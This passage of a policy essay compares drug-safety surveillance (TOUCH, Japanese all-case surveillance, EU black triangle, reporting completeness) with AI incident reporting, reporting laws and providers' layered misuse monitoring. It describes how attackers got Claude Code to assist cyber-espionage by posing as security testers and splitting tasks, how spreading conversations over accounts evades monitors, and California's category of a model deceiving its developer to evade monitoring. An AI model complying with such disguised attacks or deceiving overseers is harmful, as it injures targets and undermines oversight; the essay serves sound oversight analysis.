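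Even for PML, the programme's records could be incomplete. The six-monthly form includes a question about the patient's antibody status, but the doctor doesn't have to order the test. In the critique *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* (2016), the neurologist Avasarala reports seeing patients who stayed in the programme without being tested. There were 635 confirmed PML cases among multiple sclerosis patients by March 2016, and Avasarala didn't know whether any of them had occurred in untested patients. This is one doctor's testimony, but it shows that a programme can control every dose of a drug and still fail to collect one of the most useful facts about the patient.

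### The melanoma reports

In 2014 a doctor working with a drug safety network at the University of South Carolina treated a 43-year-old woman for melanoma of the urethra, a very unusual site. She had been taking natalizumab for a little over two years, and her case prompted Sabol and colleagues to look for others. A Boston clinic had already described two patients with melanoma in 2008. In both instances, doctors raised a possible link between natalizumab and melanoma because of individual patients, while TOUCH was running.

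Sabol and colleagues found 137 reports of melanoma after natalizumab in the FDA's database, 95 of them from the United States. They scored each report on eight clinical items: the tumour's location, its depth, whether it had reached the lymph nodes, when it started, whether the patient had moles beforehand, any family history of melanoma, any earlier immune-suppressing treatment, and whether the patient survived.

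| Source of the US report | Reports | Share of US reports |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely from TOUCH | 14 | 15% |
| Reported separately, with details added from TOUCH | 69 | 73% |
| No information from TOUCH | 12 | 13% |

The reports that came entirely from TOUCH contained a median of two of the eight items, while those that TOUCH supplemented contained four. This difference doesn't show that the programme made reports worse, because a supplemented report had two sources, and the first was somebody who had thought the case worth reporting. A better test is to compare the American reports with the 42 from other countries, where TOUCH doesn't operate. Sabol and colleagues found no reliable difference in completeness between the two groups. The foreign sample is small, and countries differ in how they collect reports, but a large effect on completeness should probably have shown up.

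The most likely explanation is the same as for clozapine and the heart. TOUCH was set up to find PML, and its forms weren't designed for tumours. Even after asking the programme for more information, investigators could get laboratory confirmation of the melanoma in only 38% of the cases in its database.

TOUCH may have captured a larger share of cases. Sabol and colleagues believe that it made doctors more likely to report melanoma, citing the high share of reports that came from doctors, about 40%, against less than 5% for some other drugs. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported in the United States or abroad. It is also uncertain whether natalizumab causes melanoma. People get melanoma without taking the drug, and some of these patients had taken only one dose before a mole changed. In a separate study that followed 4,821 natalizumab patients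 for a median of 26 months, doctors diagnosed 18 cases of PML and one melanoma.

### Following every patient in Japan

American programmes tie follow-up to restricted supply, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Japanese regulators can impose each as a separate condition of approval. They can limit which hospitals or doctors may use a drug, and they can require all-case surveillance, in which the company must collect data on every patient who takes the drug, either for an agreed period or until it reaches an agreed number of patients.

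In *Postmarketing all-case surveillance trends and contribution to safety measures* (2022), Nakao, Nakamura and colleagues counted 1,871 approvals between September 1999 and December 2019, of which 277 came with this requirement. Regulators had published re-examinations for 87 of the 277, and left the terms of approval unchanged in every case. Of these drugs, 53 had been subject to new safety measures since approval, such as a change to the package insert. The surveillance results contributed to the measures for 14 of the 53.

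Following every patient led to a documented safety measure for 14 of 87 drugs, about one in six. Most of these measures were small. Eight drugs gained possible side effects on the package insert, and one gained a new warning. Another 39 drugs received safety measures with no recorded contribution from the surveillance.

This doesn't prove that all-case surveillance is a poor method. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of the 14 problems would have surfaced anyway, or how much later. Nakao and colleagues surveyed only approved drugs that were still on the market, so they may have missed cases where surveillance helped to end a drug's use. Regulators impose the requirement mostly where there are few patients to follow. Of the drugs under all-case surveillance, 58% were for rare diseases, compared with 11% of the rest. If a drug has 500 users and none of them suffers a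 particular harm, the risk could still be 1 in 167 under the rule of three.

### Closer monitoring without restricted supply

Regulators have also tried to improve monitoring without restricting supply. The least burdensome method is to ask doctors and patients to report more. Since 2013 the European Union has published a list of medicines under additional monitoring. Their product information carries a black triangle and a request to report any suspected reaction. *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?* (Segec, Slattery and colleagues, 2020) compared monthly reports for 11 substances in the year before and the year after they joined the list, adjusting for changes in the number of users.

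None of the 11 products showed an immediate rise in reports. For two of the five new products, reports grew gradually, by 10% and 13% a month. Reports fell for three established drugs, although a second statistical method found no change for one of them, natalizumab. The most informative comparison is between Xgeva and Prolia, two brands of denosumab from the same manufacturer. Xgeva, which got the triangle, was the product whose reports rose by 13% a month, while reports for Prolia, which didn't get it, stayed flat. That is consistent with the triangle increasing reporting, but Xgeva is for cancer patients and Prolia is mainly for osteoporosis, so their patients and doctors are very different. In a related survey, only 37% of people who had reported a reaction to a drug on the list said its status had influenced them.

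Sending someone to ask doctors for reports seems to work better. For the first six months after most new drugs go on sale in Japan, the manufacturer's representatives visit hospitals and clinics every two to four weeks to collect reports. In *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan*, Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues (2015) studied five drugs from their employer, Chugai. For all five, a larger share of reports reached the company within two weeks of the reaction's onset during the visits than in the following six months. Serious reactions made up a larger share of reports after the visits ended, as one would expect if doctors mention mild ones only when asked. But almost every new Japanese drug gets these visits, so Matsuda and colleagues had no unvisited drug for comparison. Doctors may have reported faster during the visits because they are more alert when a drug is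 new.

During its first year, one of the five drugs, the osteoporosis treatment eldecalcitol, could be prescribed in Japan for only two weeks at a time. After regulators lifted the limit in April 2012, prescriptions jumped and so did reports of reactions, even though the visits had ended months earlier. Matsuda and colleagues attribute the rise in reports mainly to the extra prescriptions.

Active surveillance is the most thorough option. At a hospital in Xingtai, China, software flags abnormal prescriptions, laboratory results and scans, and doctors then check them. In *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, Hao, Du and colleagues (2026) applied this system to 500 cancer patients. Active monitoring found 160 reactions after an average of 4.2 days, compared with 50 after 10.7 days for spontaneous reporting.

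Most of the difference was in mild reactions, of which the software found 95 and spontaneous reporting found 15. For severe reactions the gap was only 20 to 15, which makes sense because doctors are much more likely to report a severe reaction than a mild one. The software also missed some reactions. The study gives a total of 185, so at least 25 must have come from spontaneous reports alone. The severity figures need some caution, because Hao and colleagues count 52 severe reactions overall but their breakdown by method accounts for at most 35. They also warn that staff at this hospital rarely used spontaneous reporting, which makes the software look better by comparison.

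Two other comparisons give much larger ratios. *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients* searched hospital records for warning signs, such as abnormal test results, and compared what it found with voluntary reports. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* followed small groups of patients using eye drops and compared the results with national reporting.

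| Study | Active surveillance | Spontaneous reporting | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, cancer drugs | 160 reactions in 500 patients | 50 in the same patients | 3 |
| *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events* | About 29% of patients | Under 1% of patients | 37 |
| *Underreporting and Triggering Factors*, glaucoma drug | 64 reactions per 10,000 daily doses | 0.004 per 10,000 daily doses | About 17,000 |

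The ratios vary so much because they depend on how minor a reaction investigators will count and how poor spontaneous reporting already was. They also don't show how well each method detects rare harms. In the glaucoma study, active monitoring recorded 94 reactions in 246 patients, a group too small to rule out any harm rarer than about 1 in 80. Spontaneous reporting produced only 75 reports from 195 million daily doses, but it was the only method with a realistic chance of detecting a very rare, severe harm.

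Detecting harms depends on what investigators ask as well as how often they ask. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* (Torre, Cary and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 69 studies that followed a defined group of users from the first dose. Many of these recorded any new health event instead of a chosen few. A Dutch study of just 398 people taking the antidepressant duloxetine found three possible new reactions, including missed periods and sensations like electric shocks. In New Zealand, a programme that sends doctors questionnaires about their patients found that about 21% of clozapine users wet the bed, roughly twice the rate on similar drugs. Embarrassed patients are unlikely to volunteer that, and no blood test would show it. But many of the studies found nothing new, including some with more than 10,000 patients. Open-ended follow-up seems good at finding fairly common harms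 that nobody had thought to ask about.

### Dangerous drugs are the ones that regulators restrict

Comparing the number of problems found in restricted and ordinary drugs would be a misleading test of whether restriction helps detection, because regulators restrict drugs they already have reason to think dangerous. Suppose 50 of 100 restricted drugs have a serious undiscovered harm, compared with 10 of 100 ordinary drugs, and regulators discover 60% of these harms in both groups. They will find 30 among the restricted drugs and six among the ordinary ones, so restriction will appear to make detection five times as good even though it made no difference.

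In Nakao and colleagues' data, cancer drugs made up 40% of approvals with all-case surveillance and 14% of the others. Cancer drugs cause a lot of harm, and their users are very ill, so more adverse events would turn up in the first group under any kind of monitoring.

The bias can also go in the other direction. Six of the 11 substances in the European study joined the list because regulators had ordered a safety study, which often happens after serious reactions are discovered. Segec and colleagues point out that by then, publicity may already have increased reporting, and doctors may have stopped giving the drug to the patients at greatest risk. Reports would then fall after the drug joined the list, regardless of the black triangle's effect. Matsuda and colleagues raise a related problem with new drugs, which doctors may give first to the sickest patients. Early users would then suffer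 more reactions than later ones, and the extra reactions found in the early months would be wrongly attributed to close monitoring.

Comparing a drug with itself under different rules avoids the worst of this problem. Researchers can compare natalizumab inside and outside TOUCH, and denosumab with and without a black triangle. Clozapine before and after June 2025 may prove the best comparison, once someone counts the cases of neutropenia. Segec and colleagues suggest that regulators could introduce a new rule in different regions at different times, so that the regions still waiting serve as a comparison, but they doubt that this is feasible for EU-wide rules.

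Incident counts for AI models will have the same flaw if developers reserve restricted release for the models that worry them most. A restricted model might have many recorded incidents because it is well monitored or because it is dangerous. A developer could learn more by releasing the same version of a model to vetted users and to the public at the same time, and searching both sets of logs in the same way. It would still have to allow for differences between the two groups of users, as with Xgeva and Prolia.

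## What incident reports contain and what they omit

Spontaneous reporting can fail because nobody reports a harm, or because a report omits so much that an investigator can't tell what happened. Capture rate measures the first failure and completeness the second, and either can improve without the other. The TOUCH programme, for instance, may have captured more melanoma cases than ordinary reporting would have, but its reports don't seem to have been more complete than those from abroad.

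### Most drug harms go unreported

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) provides a good starting estimate. It reviews 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then counted how many had reached a spontaneous reporting system. In the median study, the system had missed 94% of reactions and captured about 6%. In the 19 studies that each looked at a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85% missed and about 15% captured.

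The middle half of the under-reporting estimates ran from 82% to 98%, so capture rates of 2% and 18% are both fairly ordinary. This spread matters as much as the median, because one drug could generate nine times as many reports as an equally harmful one.

Even serious drug reactions usually go unreported. In general practice, the median share of unreported reactions was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospital studies, it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin detaches. Of 674 episodes over six years, the national monitoring programme received reports of 4%, or about 27. By contrast, staff at one Australian centre had reported 72% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions. Local habits probably explain much of this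 difference. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) links under-reporting to what clinicians know and believe about reporting.

### How to score a report

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed vigiGrade to score the completeness of reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database of drug reactions. Each report starts with a score of 1, which falls with every missing fact (Christ, Dubrall and colleagues, 2026, *Vigi4Eudra-score*).

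| Missing fact | Multiply the score by |
|---|---|
| Time from taking the drug to the reaction | 0.5 |
| Reason for treatment, outcome, patient's age, patient's sex | 0.7 for each |
| Dose, country, reporter's profession, type of report, free-text description | 0.9 for each |

A report that lacks both the time to onset and the dose scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The penalty is smaller if the report gives an approximate time to onset. A report with none of the ten facts scores 0.07. Reports that score at least 0.8 count as well documented. A report can reach that threshold without two of the minor facts (0.81), but not without the patient's sex (0.7).

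According to *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*, only 13% of 3.3 million VigiBase reports from 2007 to 2012 were well documented. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* gives an average completeness score of 0.35 before 2015 and 0.38 since. Christ and colleagues adapted the score to the European database and found that 10% of German reports from the last quarter of 2021 were well documented, compared with 30% of reports of anaphylaxis. Anaphylaxis usually starts soon after the patient takes the drug, so reporters can easily supply the time between the two, which counts most toward the score.

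If 6% of harms lead to a report and 13% of reports are well documented, then about 8 harms in every 1,000 produce a well-documented report. This assumes that the chance of a harm being reported is unrelated to how well the report is documented, so the estimate is probably too low for dramatic reactions and too high for vague ones.

Reports with higher scores seem to be more useful. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* (Dubrall, Christ and colleagues, 2025) used 479 German reports that assessors had examined one by one. In 43% of them, the assessors couldn't judge whether the drug was responsible, and those reports had lower scores than the ones where they found at least a possible link. But vigiGrade checks only whether a field is filled in, so any free text earns full marks, however uninformative. The ten facts it checks also don't include the product's batch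 number.

### Reports lose detail on the way through a company

Drug companies usually submit the least complete reports, even though they have legal duties and trained safety staff. *Comparison of the Completeness of Spontaneously Reported Adverse Drug Reactions by Consumers* (Dedefo, Kassie and colleagues, 2025) analysed 17,897 reports about diabetes drugs that Canadian and British regulators received between 2014 and 2023. It measured completeness by counting how many of the available fields were completed in each report, because the public databases don't give the time to onset, which is needed to calculate vigiGrade scores.

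| Who sent the report to the regulator | Average completeness, Canada | Average completeness, UK | Every field filled in, Canada | Every field filled in, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 82% | 80% | 53% | 38% |
| Health professionals | 82% | 82% | 49% | 47% |
| Companies | 57% | 69% | 15% | 21% |

The British average overstates how complete the companies' reports were, because one of its four fields, the outcome, was complete in every report from every source. The average of the other three (age, sex and how the patient took the drug) is about 59% for companies, 73% for consumers and 76% for health professionals.

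A company generally hears about a reaction second-hand. Dedefo and colleagues point out that it must then forward even very limited information, and that it may not collect the facts on a standard form. Details may also be lost as the report is passed on. The data can't separate these explanations from the possibility that people who go to the trouble of contacting a regulator are more thorough than people who mention a side effect to a company.

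South Korean data support the idea that the route a report takes affects how complete it is. *Differential completeness of spontaneous adverse event reports* (Oh, Baek and colleagues, 2019) scored 228,848 reports from 2016 for completeness, out of 100. The median was 95 for hospitals and clinics, 85 for consumers, 75 for pharmacies and 72 for manufacturers. Doctors were the original source of 57% of the manufacturers' reports, so poorly informed patients can't fully explain the manufacturers' low score. Hospitals had an advantage because the score gives points for assessing causation, and most Korean reports came through regional centres whose monitoring teams do this. The manufacturers' low score is especially worrying because they submitted 71% of all the serious reports.

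Averages can also hide gaps in the fields that investigators need. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* (2025), by the same team as the Canadian and British comparison, examined 290,079 reports, most of them from the FDA's database. Average completeness was 73% in Canada, 78% for the FDA, 83% in the UK and 85% in Denmark. Only 30% of the Canadian and FDA reports had every field filled in, compared with 40% in the UK and 51% in Denmark. The databases publish different fields, so the ranking of countries doesn't mean much. Half of the FDA reports didn't give the date of the reaction, which an investigator needs to calculate the time to onset.

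### Why batch numbers go missing

Biological drugs come from living cells, and small manufacturing changes can alter them. *Synthetic polypeptides using a biologic as a reference medicinal product* notes that European rules therefore require reports of adverse reactions to these drugs to identify the brand name and batch number. Joshi, Khursheed and colleagues (2022), in *Biosimilars in Oncology*, cite Dutch data in which 76% of reports on biological drugs had a traceable brand name but only 5% had a batch number.

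*Initial Results of a Prospective Study and Identification of New Strategies*, a hospital study of medicines made from blood plasma, found no brand name or batch number in any of the patient files it examined. Nurses hadn't recorded these details because they didn't know they should, had no guideline for it, and were busy. They usually threw the packaging away straight after giving the drug. For a few hours, staff could still try to work out the batch from the remaining stock. This failed in three of the four adverse events during the study, because the ward used too much of the drug or the pharmacy held several batches. Scanning a barcode would avoid the paperwork, but Joshi and colleagues report that the barcodes on some products don't include the batch number.

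Confusion over products can delay an investigation even when only a few products could be responsible. Between 1998 and 2004, European doctors saw a rise in pure red cell aplasia, in which the body stops making red blood cells, among patients taking drugs meant to stimulate red cell production. The cause was a manufacturing change to one brand, Eprex. According to *Biosimilars 101*, only three such drugs were on the market, yet identifying the one responsible was difficult and slow.

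Someone using an AI app may not know the model's exact version, which is the equivalent of a batch number in medicine. But the host's server can attach the version to every exchange it records, whereas a nurse has to copy a batch number by hand. Tracing an incident to a model version should therefore be one of the easier problems for hosted AI, provided that companies include the version with any complaint they pass on.

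### More contact with users can just mean more reports

Vetted access would give a developer regular contact with its users. Drug companies already have similar contact through patient support programmes, which help people afford a drug and take it properly. *Real-World evidence revelations* (Palffy, Lewis and Janin, 2024) examined 64 such programmes run by Novartis for sacubitril/valsartan, a heart failure drug. By October 2020 the programmes had generated 32,334 reports.

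Novartis had added two reactions to the drug's core safety information by then, hypersensitivity in 2017 and dizziness in 2020. The programmes' reports contributed to neither change, although they included 2,379 reports of dizziness, 583 of which Novartis considered possible reactions to the drug. Palffy and colleagues also cite an earlier study of nearly 1.2 million cases from support programmes, market research and social media. Those cases yielded nine valid signals, or about one per 130,000, and none led to a label change.

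The support programmes did reveal that in 9,665 of the reports, about 30%, patients were splitting tablets or taking one dose a day instead of two. Nearly half of these reports came from India, while Ireland had none. Palffy and colleagues suspect that patients who paid for the drug themselves did this to save money. Some doctors had recommended it.

The Novartis study is evidence, though not decisive evidence, against treating contact as a substitute for investigation. It covers a single drug, its main authors work for the company that has to process these reports, and a label change is a demanding test. If the drug had no common side effects left to discover, even excellent reports wouldn't have produced a signal.

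A Dutch children's hospital had much better results when it asked staff specifically about drug reactions. *Quality of Active versus Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* found that the hospital submitted 51 reports in the first year of active reporting, compared with seven to nine in each of the three years before. Forty-four of the 51 were serious, uncommon or both. A support team also completed the forms for busy doctors. A developer that phones its vetted users to ask whether they are happy with the product should probably expect results closer to Novartis's, and might learn a lot about unexpected uses but very little about rare harms.

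### What an AI investigator needs to know

An AI incident report needs dates and outcomes, as a drug report does, but an investigator also needs to know which model and version was running, whether anyone had modified it, who hosted it, what the user asked, and what the model did with any tools it controlled. Someone investigating an agent that deleted a company's files, for example, would want the agent's instructions, its permissions and a record of each command it ran.

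Official templates for incident reports cover different information. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three. The European Commission, in its draft template, asks for serial or batch numbers and software versions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asks for technical documents about the model. The OECD, an intergovernmental body, asks how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether several systems were interacting.

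No single party is likely to have all the facts. The table below shows who could supply each fact under each form of release, if they kept it.

| Fact | Internal use | Vetted access | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Developer | Developer or host | Host; perhaps the app maker | Whoever runs the copy |
| Modifications | Developer | Developer or host | Host, if the changes were made on its servers | Whoever altered the copy |
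| Identity of the host | Developer | Developer or user | Developer or app maker; often not the user | Whoever runs the copy |
| Prompts and replies | Developer | Host and user | Host, app maker and user | Whoever runs the copy, and the user |
| Tool actions | Developer | User's organisation; host for the model's requests | App maker or customer; host for the model's requests | Whoever runs the copy |
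| Harm and its outcome | Staff or an outside victim | User or victim | User or victim | User or victim |

The victim often knows little beyond the outcome. A person who loses money to a scam can report the date, the amount and the messages they received, but probably can't say whether a model wrote them, let alone which version. A host may have the scammer's whole conversation with the model but not know that anybody lost money. Both could file accurate reports, but these would be useless until somebody connected them.

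Tool actions cause a similar problem. When a hosted model generates a request to delete a file, the customer's software may carry it out. The host can log the request and whatever result the software sends back, but only the customer knows whether the deleted file was the last copy.

Vetted access does little to change which facts each party has, but it lets the developer know whom to ask for the missing ones. The developer can also require users to keep records and report harms as a condition of access. This would help with accidents and with misuse by outsiders who have broken into a vetted account, but a vetted user who is deliberately causing harm won't report it.

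The Commission's template lets a company add facts later. The company first reports what went wrong and a likely cause, then identifies the root cause in a final report. That seems sensible when several organisations hold the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues warn that open-ended questions can produce uninformative answers, and that the template doesn't define basic terms such as an incident's "end date". The end date could be the day the harm stopped or the day someone fixed the system.

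### How public databases gather AI incidents

Most of what outsiders know about AI incidents comes from the news. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects stories from news media. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more submissions. The database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 associated reports in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

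Journalists tend to start with the victim, so a news story may describe the harm well and the technology badly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) says that incident databases favour sudden, dramatic events that appear in English-language media over slow or diffuse harms. It also warns that a rising count could reflect greater exposure to AI, a larger share of incidents being recorded, or more harm per use.

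The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident requires an AI system to be implicated in an alleged harm or near miss, but it doesn't require anyone to identify the exact model. One of the classification schemes it hosts records the type of technology and marks each label as "known" or "potential". Sidhu and colleagues say that no scheme covers the whole database, so these labels can't be used to measure how often its entries identify the model. A general label such as "transformer" also wouldn't identify a version.

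Counting entries can also mislead. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, representing two harms, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composites, which presumably account for most of the harms. One composite was based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A single disclosure from a company that hosts a popular chatbot may therefore have affected the estimate more than all the individual cases that journalists found.

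News reports can also be slow. Abraham and colleagues examined 75 self-driving car incidents from the database and found a mean reporting delay of 170 days, though a few very late additions could have raised that mean. For self-driving cars, at least, news reports can be compared with better records, because California requires companies testing the cars on public roads to report collisions. The state's records also show how many miles the cars drove.

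Hosts also need reports from people. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of production incidents.

### Who has to report, and when

The main AI reporting laws put the duty on companies.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 |
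| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers, to the EU AI Office | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 hours |

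The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the New York deadline and says that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Audits might reveal incidents that a company failed to report or never noticed.

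In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks providers of systemic-risk models to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify a method of analysis.

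California's definition of an incident has four parts, three of which require actual harm. Those three cover access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a developer's loss of control of a model that results in someone being hurt or killed. The fourth is the only part that clearly requires a report before anyone is harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

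Drug law requires reports much earlier, since the American 15-day rule for serious, unexpected reactions applies even to a single suspected case. Most of the AI rules are better suited to alerting authorities to a disaster than to finding the weak early pattern that might have helped them prevent it. Some policy researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. That would help regulators find early patterns, but it could overwhelm them with reports as uninformative as those from the Novartis programmes.

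Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports Europe does require go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. If authorities in France, Germany and Spain each receive one report of the same unusual failure, nobody may realise that there are three.

### What an open-weight developer could report

These laws send information through companies, and drug reports that take that route are the least detailed. A company that hosts its own model could file much more detailed reports than a drug manufacturer, since it can add the model version and the conversation from its own records. A developer whose model runs on other people's machines, much like the manufacturer, has to rely on what strangers tell it.

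Such a developer knows how it trained the original model, which tests it ran and when it published each version. It may learn of a harm from a journalist, a researcher or a hosting company. It usually won't know whether someone had altered the copy involved, and it won't have the prompts or tool actions unless someone provides them. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer that never learns of a harm doesn't miss the deadline.

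Two of California's four categories also make little sense for a copy running outside the developer's systems. One is unauthorised access to the weights, which nobody needs if the weights are already public. The other is deceiving the developer to evade its monitoring, which can't happen where the developer isn't monitoring. Deception is the only category that can apply before harm occurs, so the law's coverage of early incidents is mostly relevant to models that developers run themselves.

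An open-weight developer could still file a useful report if it separated what it knew from what it had heard. It could state which model the source named and what evidence supported this, and mark the version, modifications and prompts as known, estimated or unknown. If the developer had the prompt, it could test it on the original weights and report whether the behaviour recurred. Failing to reproduce the behaviour wouldn't rule out the model as the cause, because the prompt might be incomplete or the copy used in the incident might have been altered.

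The business running the copy could often settle the matter by checking its logs. But the EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk applies only to their providers, so a business that merely deploys one doesn't have to report unless its own system counts as high-risk.

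## What a provider can see when it hosts the model

A company that hosts its own model can search its logs for harms instead of waiting for someone to report them. These logs are far more detailed than the insurance claims that drug regulators use, because a claim shows only that a patient saw a doctor or collected a drug. Monitoring use directly may also let the company respond to misuse faster, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which is based on a 2024 workshop. The number of harms the company catches depends on what happens between a user's request and the company's decision to act.

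### From a request to a decision

Providers check conversations in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. The first layer is a live classifier, software that screens requests and replies while the user waits. It has to be quick because it runs on everything. It may block an exchange, or let it through and flag it. Flagged exchanges go to slower classifiers, which can do more computation because nobody is waiting for an answer. The provider can also search its stored logs from time to time for patterns that don't show up in any single exchange.

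The provider then works out which accounts are linked. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake news. In another case, Anthropic's investigators traced an account's logins to proxy servers that a group of banned accounts had also used.

Human investigators then try to find out what the user was doing and, if possible, who they are. At Anthropic, their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources, according to *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team. If the investigators find serious misuse, the provider can ban the accounts, warn victims or other companies, or refer the case to the police. The provider can decide on a ban alone, but before giving a warning or referral it must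 also identify someone who can use the information and decide that the danger justifies disclosing what a customer wrote.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare, which makes it hard to find even with a good detector. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles 10 million conversations a day and that 1 in 100,000 is seriously harmful. Its live detector catches 90% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. A slower automated review then keeps 90% of the correct flags and clears 99% of the false ones.

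| | Harmful conversations | Harmless conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| Flagged by the live detector | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second review | 81 | About 100 | 45% |

Without the second review, more than 99% of flags would be false alarms. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each flag, the provider would need over 300 people working eight-hour days. With the second review, it would need about six. But it would also miss nine more harmful conversations, lowering the capture rate from 90% to 81%.

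The example probably overstates how well the second review would work. The 10,000 false alarms are the harmless conversations that look most like misuse, such as a novelist plotting a murder or a student doing security homework, and the same features may well fool a slower classifier. If it cleared only 90% of them, about 1,000 would remain and 7.5% of the remaining flags would be correct.

Staffing also limits the capture rate. If investigators had time to review only 50 of the 181 remaining flags and picked them at random, they would reach about 22 of the day's 100 harmful conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that this problem may get worse as AI systems grow more complex, because a more sensitive monitor produces more alerts for people to check.

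Looking at whole accounts can help a lot. If someone has 20 harmful conversations, each written carefully enough to have only a 10% chance of raising a flag, the account has a 61% chance of collecting at least two flags. An ordinary user with 20 conversations and a 0.1% false-alarm rate has about a 0.02% chance. Two flags on one account are therefore far stronger evidence of misuse than one, although the novelist could also collect several. If the misuser spreads the 20 conversations over 20 accounts, each flag will look like an isolated false alarm unless the provider links the accounts.

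### Problems that people notice first

Figures are available for a related problem, failures of the service itself. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) covers incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's GPT models for business customers. People such as engineers and customers raised 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services.

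Most of these incidents did not involve misuse. About half of the severe ones were slowdowns or outages, and another 36% were failures to deploy a model or the resources it needed. In the remaining 14.5%, the model ran normally but produced bad output, or a content filter malfunctioned. Users often had to report bad output, probably because the monitors measured speed and error rates, which can be normal even when the output is nonsense.

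Only 11% of the monitors' alarms were false, compared with 99% in the worked example. The gap makes sense because outages are fairly common and easy to define. For example, one of Microsoft's monitors raised an alarm if more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. Nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a conversation is part of a fraud.

The 38.3% figure shows that even a large, experienced host relied heavily on people to tell it about failures. It doesn't measure the share of failures that the monitors missed, because the data leave out failures that nobody noticed, and a customer may sometimes have complained before a monitor could react. Monitoring may have improved since early 2024, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview then.

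Automated alerts were more complete than human reports. They could identify the failing service and include diagnostic data, and about 91% reached the right team at the first attempt, compared with 86% of the human reports. Engineers also fixed problems faster when monitors had reported them.

### Misuse that Anthropic detected

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber-espionage campaign that used its own model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a tool for writing and running software, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved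 the major steps.

The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked acceptable alone. According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, the group sent several requests a second, far faster than a person could type. Monitoring an account over time can reveal this kind of pattern, which a check on a single request would miss.

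Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. It doesn't say when the misuse began, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection took. The group also seems to have given other teams its access to some victims' networks, and banning its Claude accounts couldn't undo that.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives five of them.

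| Operation | When it began | When and how Anthropic noticed | Scale | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake local news sites run by a French advertising agency | Sites registered in mid-2025 | Regional investigations; coordinated articles on September 11, 2025 | About 70 sites and 8,913 articles | Ban; details shared with other companies |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | No date given | Tip from outside researchers; no date given | Daily broadcasts | Ban; new automated detection |
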